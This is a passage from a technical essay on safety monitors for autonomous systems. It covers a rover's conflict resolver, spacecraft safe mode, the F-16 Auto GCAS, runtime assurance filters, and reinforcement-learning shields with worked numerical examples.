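In the rover example, interference can represent lost reward, and the worst severity can represent the penalty. With a slack of 0, the rover has to keep its speed, while a slack of 1 lets it slow down, which reduces the worst severity from 3 to 2. A slack of 3 would also let it stop, but it would still slow down instead, because stopping has a worst severity of 3.

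The slack limits the expected loss over the whole task, not at each step. If a storm is certain and lasts for ten steps, a slack of 1 allows the rover to slow down on only one of them. Slowing down on all ten would require a slack of 10. But if only one trip in ten meets such a storm, slowing down throughout every storm loses an average of 10% × 10 = 1 unit per trip, so a slack of 1 is enough. Precautions against rare dangers therefore need little slack, provided that the model is right about how rare the dangers are.

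Putting the task first suits side effects that are a nuisance rather than a danger. The agent has to learn the penalty and may learn it wrongly, so the slack limits how much a mistaken penalty can degrade the task. In a 2021 survey, Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein of UMass asked 183 people about side effects of a robot vacuum cleaner and of an autonomous vehicle. Respondents were willing to tolerate side effects that were not critical to safety, but they wanted as few as possible and trusted a system less if it failed to reduce them over time. The survey supports putting the task first only for side effects that don't threaten safety, and people may react differently to a system in their home than their answers suggest.

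Severity should come first when the harm could also end the task. Suppose the rest of the rover's mission is worth 1,000 units of reward and keeping its speed adds a 4% chance of losing the rover. The expected loss is 40 units, compared with 1 unit for slowing down. If the task process's model included this danger, the rover would slow down even with a slack of 0. The table gives keeping the speed an interference of 0 because it counts only lost time. When the two orders disagree about such a danger, they do so partly because the task model omits it.

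In the 2022 article's other approach, a person makes small changes to the agent's surroundings so that its actions do less harm. Respondents to the 2021 survey were willing to do this and to give feedback. Someone at home might move a vase out of a vacuum cleaner's way, but nobody can clear rocks for a rover on Mars, so the rover has to rely more on its own precautions.

The balance between safety and the task can change during a mission. Seward, Agate and Pace used utility theory, which expresses the worth of outcomes as numbers, to give an autonomous vehicle adjustable "values". In limited simulations, they could make its behaviour either "safety conscious" or "task achieving". In the rover example, a weight of 0.5 gives the cautious choice and 2 gives the hurried one. A rover team might reasonably raise the weight towards the end of a mission, when losing the rover would mean losing less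 science.

Priorities can also depend on the situation. Robohub's *programming safety into self driving cars* describes a planning method by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib for balancing several objectives, such as safety and speed. In their experiment with a semi-autonomous car, the decision to transfer control depended on the driver's fatigue, and the car favoured roads it could drive by itself when the driver was tired. A rover could similarly give dust more priority when its batteries are low.

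### Dangers that combine

Separate safety processes can miss a danger that arises only from a combination of conditions. Suppose a slope has a tilt severity of 2 and its loose soil has a traction severity of 2. Together, they might let the rover slide into a crater, which would deserve a severity of 3. Neither process reports a 3, because each models only one of the two conditions. The resolver could treat every pair of 2s as a 3, but it would then overreact when the two conditions do not make each other worse.

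Engineers could add a process for sliding, with a model of both the slope and the soil. If each of the original models has 50 states, the combined one may need 2,500. This loses some of the benefit of separate models, but only for concerns known to interact. As Fraunhofer notes, exposure to a danger, its severity and how far the system can control it can all differ completely between situations, so a fixed severity for each slope would not be enough.

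Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues of UMass (2024) studied a similar problem among agents that can each perform their own task well but cause side effects when they work near one another. For example, two robots that each leave enough room in a corridor might block it together. The researchers' learning method puts the agents' tasks first, allowing only a limited loss in task performance (the slack), and uses models of human feedback to reduce the joint side effects. It did better than methods without collaboration in two test domains.

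Forecasts can also be wrong because a safety process does not control what the rover does next. In the dust storm, the traction process might rate slowing down as a 2 because it forecasts that the rover will speed up again after one step. If the storm lasts ten steps, that rating is too low, because the resolver may keep choosing the slow setting while the wheels sink deeper. New ratings at every step would reveal the growing danger, but they help only if the rover can still drive out when the traction severity reaches 3.

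A resolver that decides afresh at every step could also make the rover repeatedly slow down and speed up when the dust reading hovers around the boundary between two levels. To avoid this, the resolver could slow the rover at the first high reading but let it speed up only after several steps of lower readings. This would delay the return to normal speed, which would increase interference slightly and lengthen the rover's time on soft soil.

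### Safe mode as the simple alternative

Spacecraft have long used a much simpler response to faults, called safe mode. *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Mobility Engineering, 2025) explains that a spacecraft in safe mode does as little damage to itself as possible while scientists on the ground use the data to diagnose the fault and develop a solution. Safe mode protects the spacecraft by halting its task, sometimes for a fault that would have done little harm. The other traditional method is redundancy, which lets the task continue. For example, a spacecraft can shut off a faulty thruster and use a backup set.

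A spacecraft can enter safe mode without diagnosing the problem, so safe mode can help with faults that nobody anticipated, whereas a system of safety processes has no rating for a danger that none of its processes covers. But safe mode works only if the craft can wait in reasonable safety. A spacecraft coasting between planets often can, while a rover on soft soil may not be able to. In the example, stopping has the highest interference of the three settings and still leaves traction at severity 3.

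A Mars rover's drilling arm has separate fault monitors that all trigger the same simple response. Mars Daily describes several limits, including one on how far the rover's tilt may change while the arm is working. If a rock fractures or one of the drill's stabilisers slips, the software can set an error flag that prevents further movements. The operations team may then inspect the data the next day to find the cause. Because the response is always the same, the monitors cannot make conflicting recommendations, so the arm needs no conflict resolver. However, a brief slip can stop drilling for a day, though the team also learns something about the terrain from each fault.

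How often this happens depends on the details of each limit, such as the period over which the software averages its readings. Suppose the limit is 10 units of force, the normal load is 2 units, and a slipping stabiliser causes a jolt of 30 units for 0.2 seconds. The load averages 7.6 units over one second, which lets the arm continue, but 13.2 units over half a second, which stops it. A longer period avoids more false alarms but can hide a short, damaging jolt. The rover's engineers chose their settings through analysis and testing.

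A rover could use safety processes for familiar dangers and keep safe mode for readings that fit none of the processes' models. It would halt its task less often than a rover with only safe mode, and it could still respond to unexpected situations. The designers would have to decide how poor the fit must be before the rover enters safe mode, and what it should do if unfamiliar readings appear where stopping is dangerous.

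### Checking before choosing

Some conflicts disappear when the rover has better information. Suppose that in the original example there is a 60% chance that the dust reading is wrong and the air is clear. In clear air, dust severity is 1 under every setting, so the severity-first choice is to keep the speed. A cautious resolver that does not check will slow the rover down, at an interference of 1. If a reliable check adds 0.2 to the interference, the rover will need to slow down only 40% of the time, and the expected interference falls to 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6.

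If the storm were certain in the same situation, checking the soil would be useless. On soft soil, the rover should slow down. On firm soil, traction severity would be 1 under every setting, but the rover should still slow down because of the dust. However uncertain the rover is about the soil, a check is useful only if some possible result would change its choice.

On real rovers, checks can take up a substantial part of the driving time. Biesiadecki (2007) describes how drivers on Earth selected a driving mode each Martian day for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. In flat areas with little chance of losing traction, they often used directed driving, the fastest mode, in which the rover follows a single path without using images to adapt to the terrain. On more difficult ground, such as slopes of 15 to 30 degrees, they added one or more capabilities such as terrain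 assessment and visual odometry, which measures the rover's movement by comparing successive images. Processing each pair of stereo images often took two to three minutes, so a drive with 20 pairs would need 40 to 60 minutes of processing.

The drivers resolved the conflict between safety and the task themselves, usually before the rover had taken close-up images of the ground. An onboard resolver can choose at each step, but the safety processes have to share the rover's computer and cameras. If each check takes minutes, a parallel design cannot run every check at every step without slowing the task, which it is supposed to avoid disrupting. It needs a way to decide which checks are worth the time they take.

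*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* measures the resources used for sensing by a robot whose planner is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Whenever the planner proposes an irreversible action while at least one of the action's preconditions is undecided, the evaluation compares the resources used with a theoretical lower bound. A system that checked everything before every action might avoid hazards but would score badly.

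One of the test scenarios is a delivery to an occupied destination. The evaluators inserted the handover once the rover had arrived and was holding the cargo, and they repeated the runs until this had happened three times for each decision rule. Handing over the cargo would finish the task, but the site is not clear. Waiting takes time, but a delay is less serious than a handover that the rover cannot undo.

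## Aircraft that override the pilot only when they must

An aircraft in a steep dive cannot stop and gather more information, as a rover often can. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014, constantly predicts whether the aircraft would still clear the ground if a recovery started now. When there is almost no margin left, it takes control from the pilot, pulls the aircraft up and gives control back. Here the pilot is the task process, and Auto GCAS is a meta-level with one safety concern and one recovery action.

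Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a training flight over the Arizona desert in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning called "altitude" and "pull up", and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student woke to the word "recover", saw the ground coming up fast and started to pull, but the automatic manoeuvre had already begun.

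The warnings were accurate, but an unconscious pilot could not act on them. Pilots incapacitated this way stay so for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). At 900 feet a second, roughly the average rate of descent in this dive, an aircraft would fall 24,300 feet in those 27 seconds.

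### Predicting the recovery and starting it late

Auto GCAS predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take, adds a safety buffer, and compares the result with a terrain profile it generates from stored elevation data. While the path clears the profile, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As soon as the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

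The height needed for a recovery varies with the dive angle, so no fixed minimum altitude suits every dive, even though one would be simpler. For a rough estimate, suppose that the aircraft flies at 250 m/s, the roll takes one second, and the pull then bends the flight path into a circular arc. With about 1 G of the pull offsetting gravity, the radius of the arc is 250² / (4 × 9.81), or about 1,590 m. At a dive angle of θ, the aircraft loses 250 · sin θ metres during the roll and 1,590 · (1 − cos θ) metres during the pull.

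| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll | Height lost in the pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 43 m | 24 m | about 70 m |
| 50° | 192 m | 568 m | about 760 m |
| 70° | 235 m | 1,046 m | about 1,280 m |

By predicting the recovery, the system can allow low flying and still intervene high enough in a steep dive. With a fixed floor of 1,280 m, it would take control from every pilot who flew low on purpose, and a floor of 70 m would be far too low for a steep dive.

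The designers also had to decide how long the system should wait before intervening. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. They then rated the timing of the recovery and their anxiety. From this, the researchers derived a criterion based on "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

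Once Auto GCAS starts the manoeuvre, it continues until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched design. An unlatched system would return control as soon as the predicted recovery cleared the terrain again. If the pilot were unconscious, the aircraft could then drop back into the dive and trigger another recovery.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

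The high-level requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of precedence, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order might seem counter-intuitive for a collision avoidance system, but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance.

To avoid doing harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic flight-stabilising feature called MCAS on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings, leading to two crashes that killed all 346 people on board.

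To limit interference, Auto GCAS does not activate during landings. Pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. The off switch helped earn their trust, but it also made false alarms more harmful. During development, one pilot said a single false recovery would probably cause pilots to turn the system off.

Suppose a system prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but needless recoveries lead pilots to turn it off on a third of flights. If the risk is the same on every flight, it prevents about 65% of collisions overall. A system that starts its recovery later and prevents 90% would do better if pilots always left it on. The threshold rule for interventions should therefore include, in the penalty for a needless recovery, the protection pilots lose on later flights by turning the system off.

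Nobody could apply the order of precedence literally, because a system that never activated would satisfy the first two requirements. The designers instead set an acceptable level of interference, such as the 1.5-second criterion, and tried to prevent as many collisions as they could within that limit. The rover's method is similar but reverses the roles, setting an acceptable level of severity and minimizing interference within it.

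### Eleven aircraft and twelve pilots

Air Combat Command reported 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights, in a programme that ended in 2010. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software. According to the latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

AFRL also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. The count of saves cannot confirm the 98%, because it omits the crashes the system failed to prevent and its needless recoveries.

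Counting an activation as a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two incidents the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft, but would have been too late on their own. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) describes three activations on F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. The Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin Skunk Works, one of the software's developers, considered only one of them definite.

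The US Navy and Marine Corps have been slower to adopt automatic recovery. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy wrote in its budget request for 2026 that Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades. One obstacle was testing. The Super Hornet programme manager, quoted in Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System*, expected easy installation but expensive testing, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

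In November 2025, the Navy announced that it had finished evaluating a related system, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS), for the Marine Corps' older F/A-18s. According to The Defense Post, two squadrons flew 32 flights to evaluate the system's logic and its responses to different dives, another 16 over desert and mountains to look for false warnings and needless recoveries, and another 16 at full performance. A quarter of the 64 flights therefore tested for interference. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, quotes a test director who warned that the system "doesn't replace disciplined flight planning". ATAWS is a precursor to Auto GCAS on the newer Super Hornets and Growlers, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in 2026 that the Navy would begin installing it.

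### Switching to a recovery controller

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, a design in which a monitor checks the main controller's commands while the system is running, and a recovery controller replaces or modifies them when necessary. The main controller can be a person, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network. The monitor needs only the system's state and the requested command, so engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the proof that the monitor keeps the system safe. The meta-level of Svegliato and colleagues' car, by contrast, relied on status signals from the route planner.

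In a version called the Simplex architecture, the system switches completely from the main controller to the recovery controller. Suppose that a vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and that its recovery controller brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v² / (2a) = 10 × 0.1 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 1 + 10 = 11 m.

The last safe place to switch is therefore 11 m from the wall. At 10.5 m, the vehicle has not hit anything, but a collision is already inevitable. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which is all states that break no safety rule now, from the safe set, which is the states from which a controller can obey the rules indefinitely. The monitor has to keep the vehicle in the safe set.

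To do so, it must test the state that the requested command would lead to. Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 s and the wall is 11.4 m away. Braking now would stop the vehicle in time, but if the monitor lets it continue at 10 m/s, the wall will be only 10.4 m away at the next check, which is too close to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch now.

Engineers can calculate the whole safe set in advance for a vehicle and a wall. That is much harder for an aircraft above mountains, where safety depends on speed, attitude and the shape of the ground. Auto GCAS instead simulates one recovery from the current state. Such simulations generally cover only a few seconds, so they must end in a state known to be safe indefinitely. A ground vehicle might end up stopped in a safe place, an aircraft circling clear of the terrain, and a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

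This approach can use a recovery controller that engineers do not fully trust. Before accepting each command, the monitor checks that a safe escape path would still exist afterwards. If the recovery controller later fails to find a new path, the system can follow the last one that passed the check. The safety guarantee depends on the monitor's check and the stored path, so the recovery controller could be a neural network.

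A system with only one recovery manoeuvre can intervene needlessly. In a narrow valley, for example, a turn might still be possible when a straight pull-up is not. A monitor with several manoeuvres can wait until only one of them would still work. The F-16 version of Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine.

Different dangers may still require incompatible recoveries, as on the planetary rover. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, one modular design responds to the more critical danger first, so it may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues note that integration greatly increases cost and development time. Separate monitors are easier to verify, although the component that chooses between them needs more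 scrutiny.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A complete switch can be more disruptive than necessary, and repeated switching can wear out a vehicle's actuators. A minimal-change filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the requested one. At every step, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ · h(x).

Here x is the state and u is the filter's command. The function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and ḣ is the rate of change of h under u. The condition lets h fall no faster than the gain γ times its current value. At the edge h is zero, so it cannot fall and the state cannot leave the safe set.

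Suppose a vehicle at x = 8 m must not go past x = 10 m, and the command u is its speed toward that limit. The distance to the limit, h = 10 − x, is 2 m and shrinks at rate u. At a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 1 × 2 = 2 m/s. If the main controller outputs 3 m/s, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s, while a recovery controller that stops the vehicle would send 0. The filter would leave a command of 1 m/s unchanged. If the main controller keeps outputting 3 m/s, the remaining distance after t seconds is 2·e^(−t) m, or 0.74 m after one second and 0.27 m after two, so the vehicle approaches the limit without reaching it.

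This example assumes that the vehicle can change its speed instantly. When braking is limited to 5 m/s², a suitable function is h = 10d − v², where d is the distance to a wall and v is the speed. h is zero when full braking would stop the vehicle exactly at the wall. The command u is now an acceleration, and at 10 m/s with a gain of 1, the condition becomes u ≤ (h − 100) / 20. The table compares the filter with a Simplex switch at that speed, ignoring delays.

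| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows | Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 100 | 0 m/s² | No intervention |
| 15 m | 50 | −2.5 m/s² | No intervention |
| 12 m | 20 | −4 m/s² | No intervention |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Full braking |

The filter starts to slow the vehicle at 20 m, while the switch does not override the main controller until 10 m. The filter's change to each command is minimal for the chosen gain, but the filter does not intervene as late as possible. With a gain of 4, it would start to brake at 12.5 m, but more abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues also found the filters slightly more conservative than the switches in their simulations of a similar vehicle.

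Gentle corrections are useful when the main controller's exact behaviour matters. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet, runs code that its users submit. Checking every program in advance would be impractical, so a filter prevents collisions while keeping the robots' movements close to what the users requested. A fighter pilot might find frequent small corrections more intrusive than a rare, abrupt recovery, which is one reason to prefer a late switch in fighter aircraft.

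### How the guarantee depends on the model

A mathematical guarantee applies to the model of the vehicle, but a real vehicle may behave differently. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s². It now needs 1 + 12.5 = 13.5 m to stop. If the monitor still switches at 11 m, the vehicle hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 10), or about 4.5 m/s.

Engineers can allow for this by specifying a range of conditions and requiring the system to be safe in all of them. If braking may be as weak as 3 m/s², the monitor has to switch about 17.7 m from the wall. The vehicle will then stop almost 7 m short of the wall on a dry road, but may still hit it on ice. A wider range extends the guarantee to more situations but causes more interference. Longer predictions are also less accurate, because noise has more time to push the real path away from the simulated one.

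The guarantee also depends on the sensors and computers that supply the monitor's inputs. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea during a night training flight, killing its pilot. He had reported a computer malfunction that kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft had no Auto GCAS, partly because older F-16s have analogue flight controls and need a special computer and extensive rewiring to run it.

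Investigators concluded that Auto GCAS would not have directly addressed the navigation failure, but they urged the air force to install it faster, according to Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash*. The pilot had become disoriented after flying through cloud, and automatic recovery can help in such situations. But if the faulty computer had also supplied data to Auto GCAS, the system should not have intervened. In May, the air force expected to start the upgrade in July and equip all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

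Runtime assurance moves much of the burden of proof from the main controller to the monitor, so engineers have good reason to keep the monitor simple. The standards organisation ASTM based its standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on the Simplex architecture, and a later version allowed for filters. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple main controller would be enough, because a monitor adds cost and components that can fail.

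### Leaving the task achievable

A monitor can make a system safe but useless, like the rover that never sets off. Researchers who design safety monitors for robots call a monitor permissive when it lets the system reach the states it needs for its work. In one method, engineers divide the robot's states into safe, warning and catastrophic. A program then searches for interventions in the warning states that make every catastrophic state unreachable but still let the robot function.

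The strictest form of permissiveness requires that every non-catastrophic state remain reachable from every other. This can rule out sensible monitors, such as one that prevents a robot from reaching 2.9 m/s when it works at 1 m/s and must never reach 3 m/s. A much weaker form requires only that each state be reachable from the starting state, which would allow an emergency stop to disable the robot permanently.

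Requiring access only to the safe states would not solve the problem either. One maintenance robot has to move very close to airport runway lights to measure them, which its collision monitor treats as a warning state. In the researchers' method, engineers therefore list the states that each function requires, and the program looks for a monitor that always leaves a way to reach them. If it finds none, the engineers can make a function less demanding, for example by accepting slower movement, allow an intervention to end the function, or give the function up.

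Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for civil aircraft, can select an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land after a pilot becomes incapacitated (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, so the pilot can usually continue the mission, but Autoland is designed to end the flight without reaching the original destination. Missing the destination matters little if nobody can fly the aircraft, but it matters more if the pilots still can.

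Autoland engaged automatically in its first real emergency, when the cabin altitude rose above safe levels. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reported that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They let the system land near Denver because of the icing, the mountains and the poor visibility. Regulators have since approved it for more aircraft, including the HondaJet Elite II in February 2026 and the PC-12 PRO that September. Daleo (2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland. Its failure rate in service is unknown because only one real activation has been recorded.

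A permissive monitor leaves a route to the goal open, but the main controller still has to find it. Suppose the limit in the filter example is the edge of a pillar and the goal is directly behind it. The main controller requests 3 m/s straight ahead and 0 m/s sideways, written (3, 0). The filter sends (2, 0), a squared change of 1. The command (2, 1) would also satisfy the limit and start to take the vehicle around the pillar, but the filter doesn't choose it because its squared change is 2. If the main controller keeps requesting (3, 0), the vehicle will slow down in front of the pillar and never reach the goal, even though the filter would have allowed a sideways command at any time.

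The smallest change now can therefore cause the longest delay later. A filter that minimised the expected delay in reaching the goal could choose the sideways step, but it would need a model of the task, which runtime assurance normally does not use. Some systems instead learn from experience when to switch and which recoveries lead back towards the goal.

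## Learning when to recover and how to recover towards the goal

Opening a parachute will usually bring a failing drone down gently, but it ends the mission. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a monitor to decide when such a drastic recovery is worthwhile. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Later researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the recovery itself, so that a system could return to safety and still make progress on its task.

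### A learned trigger for a parachute

The simulated drone had six rotors and an ordinary autopilot, and it had to stay inside a geofence, which is a box of airspace around its planned route. Lazarus and colleagues modeled the monitor's decision as an MDP. The state covers the drone and its surroundings, which the simulator describes with more than 250 variables. At every step the monitor can let the flight continue or deploy the parachute, and it cannot undo a deployment. The reward is 0 while the drone stays inside the geofence, −1 if it leaves, and −α for deploying.

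If this were the last chance to deploy the parachute and it always worked, the usual intervention threshold would be a probability of α. The MDP also accounts for the chance to deploy later, so the trained monitor can wait as long as waiting adds little expected loss.

The researchers wanted a monitor that engineers could verify, so they avoided neural networks. Their monitor computes a weighted sum of a few features for each action and picks the action with the higher total. The features are the drone's speed and its distance to the edge in three directions, the wind speed in two directions, and whether the parachute is already open.

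In early training, the monitor opened the parachute on every flight. Reinforcement learning needs some random actions to discover better ones, but a single random deployment ends the flight. Suppose the monitor acts at random on 1% of steps, and half of those actions deploy the parachute. Over 1,000 steps, only about 0.7% of flights would avoid a random deployment, so the monitor would get almost no data on completed missions. The researchers solved this by first training the monitor on flights controlled by a simple rule that deploys the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge.

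They then compared the trained monitor with that rule in random winds that pushed about a quarter of unmonitored flights out of the geofence. They varied α and the fixed distance to test each method at settings from cautious to permissive. The trained monitor consistently offered a better trade-off between deploying rarely and staying inside the geofence.

The simple rule is a weak baseline because it ignores speed and wind. It would open the parachute even if the drone were flying away from a nearby edge. A monitor that predicts the drone's path, as Auto GCAS does, would have been a harder test. The trained monitor adds features but cannot multiply them, so an eastward speed changes its totals by the same amount near the eastern edge as near the western one. This may matter little on the one short mission tested, but it could matter a lot on other routes.

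In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to find switching rules for simulated aircraft with more complex safety requirements. Their method can guarantee safety, and it used the experimental controller more of the time than existing methods did.

A learned trigger is only as good as the penalties in its reward. With α at 0.02, leaving the geofence counts as 50 times as bad as deploying the parachute. If leaving it above a crowd is really 1,000 times as bad, the monitor should deploy when the probability of leaving reaches 0.1%, but it will wait until 2%. More training would only fit the monitor more closely to the wrong penalty. The single penalty also gives the same threshold above a crowd and above an empty field. Designers could vary the penalty with what lies below, but the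 monitor would then need a feature that represents it.

### Checking an action by simulating the recovery

Lazarus and colleagues took the recovery as given and learned only when to use it. Model predictive shielding, which Bastani introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), also starts from a given recovery controller. It puts a monitor, called a shield, around a learned policy, and can do so while the policy is still training. At every step, the shield works as follows:

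1. It predicts the state that the learned policy's proposed action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the recovery controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a set of states where the recovery controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, the shield allows the proposed action.
4. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state first, or runs out of steps, the recovery controller acts instead.

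A state that passes this test is called recoverable. The recovery controller usually does something simple, such as braking as hard as possible, and ignores the task. In one set of simulations, the goal lies inside a rotating circular wall with a small opening. Whenever the robot tries to go through the opening and the shield intervenes, the recovery controller pushes it back outside, so the learned policy gets little experience inside the wall. In many of these simulations, the shield intervened more often as training went on, because the policy headed more directly for the goal and kept getting blocked.

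### Planning a recovery that makes progress

Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept the shield's test but changed what happens when an action fails it. Their system searches for a short sequence of actions that maximises

Σᵢ γⁱ · R(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum runs over the first n steps. Every state along the way has to be recoverable. R is the reward for a step, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q is the learned policy's own estimate of the total reward still to come. The system carries out only the first action of the plan and then starts again with a new proposal from the learned policy. If the search finds no plan, the ordinary recovery controller takes over.

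Suppose a robot is approaching a pillar, and its goal is directly behind the pillar, as in the earlier example where a filter left a vehicle stuck. A puddle to the right of the goal would slow the robot down. The numbers below are illustrative and ignore discounting.

| Five-step plan | Always recoverable? | Reward over five steps | Estimated reward afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | No | −5 | 90 | Excluded |
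| Brake and wait | Yes | −5 | 60 | 55 |
| Around the left side | Yes | −5 | 80 | 75 |
| Around the right side | Yes | −5 | 72 | 67 |

The planner goes left. The puddle is more than five steps away, so it affects the choice only through Q.

The safety guarantee follows by induction. If the system starts in a recoverable state, every action it takes leads to another recoverable state. An action from the learned policy has passed the test, a planned action satisfies the same condition, and the recovery controller by assumption never leaves the recoverable states. The system therefore never enters an unsafe state, even during training. But the proof assumes a perfect, deterministic model of how the world responds to each action.

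Banerjee and colleagues also bounded the reward that the system loses by recovering. Write V\*(s) for the highest reward achievable from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. For the planner's first action a, they show that

0 ≤ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + ε

where B is the largest error in the learned estimate Q over the states reachable in n steps. The term ε is the shortfall from an incomplete search, and it approaches zero as the search grows.

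The factor γⁿ shrinks exponentially with n, but it is still 0.95 when γ = 0.99 and n = 5, the planning horizon in the main experiments. Halving the bound through planning alone would take about 69 steps, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. At short horizons, improving Q tightens the bound much more than adding planning steps. The planner may use only recoverable states, but the proof compares its plan with the best sequence of actions overall. If the best route passes through a gap where the recovery controller could not stop in time, the planner will never take it, however long it searches.

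The researchers tested the method on 13 simulated benchmarks, eight of which had moving obstacles or walls. The table shows the four benchmarks with moving hazards and a robot that can accelerate in any direction. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps.

| Benchmark | Interventions per episode, original shield | Interventions, with planner | Return, original shield | Return, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
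| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One rotating wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thicker rotating walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

Averaged over all eight dynamic benchmarks, the planner reduced interventions per episode by 76%, from 90.4 to 21.3, according to the paper's results table. (The paper's text gives different averages, 124.1 and 24.7.) The gain was smallest for a two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, where interventions fell from 144.9 to 105.2. The planner makes each recovery more useful, and because the learned policy trains on the planner's actions, the policy also needs recovery less often.

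Three other methods had no shield and relied on penalties or limits on safety violations during training. None of them achieved a positive average return on any dynamic benchmark. The penalties were so harsh that the robots learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. On the hardest benchmark in the table, one of these methods had no safety violations but a return of −4.1. Underestimating the harm from a drone above a crowd is the opposite error, which makes the penalty too low. A shield makes either error less dangerous because it blocks unrecoverable actions whatever the penalty. If the model is correct, a badly chosen penalty can ruin the robot's performance but cannot cause a collision.

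Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would cover 4 m in that time. The code was unoptimised and ran on a single thread, so a faster version is plausible, but a real vehicle's recoverability test would have to account for the delay.

### When a gentler recovery justifies more caution

A less disruptive recovery also justifies intervening at a lower probability of harm. Suppose harm causes a loss of 1000 and the recovery always prevents it. If an abrupt stop causes a loss of 30 through delay, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 3%. If a planned detour causes a loss of only 6, the threshold falls to 0.6%. At a probability of 1%, only the detour is worthwhile.

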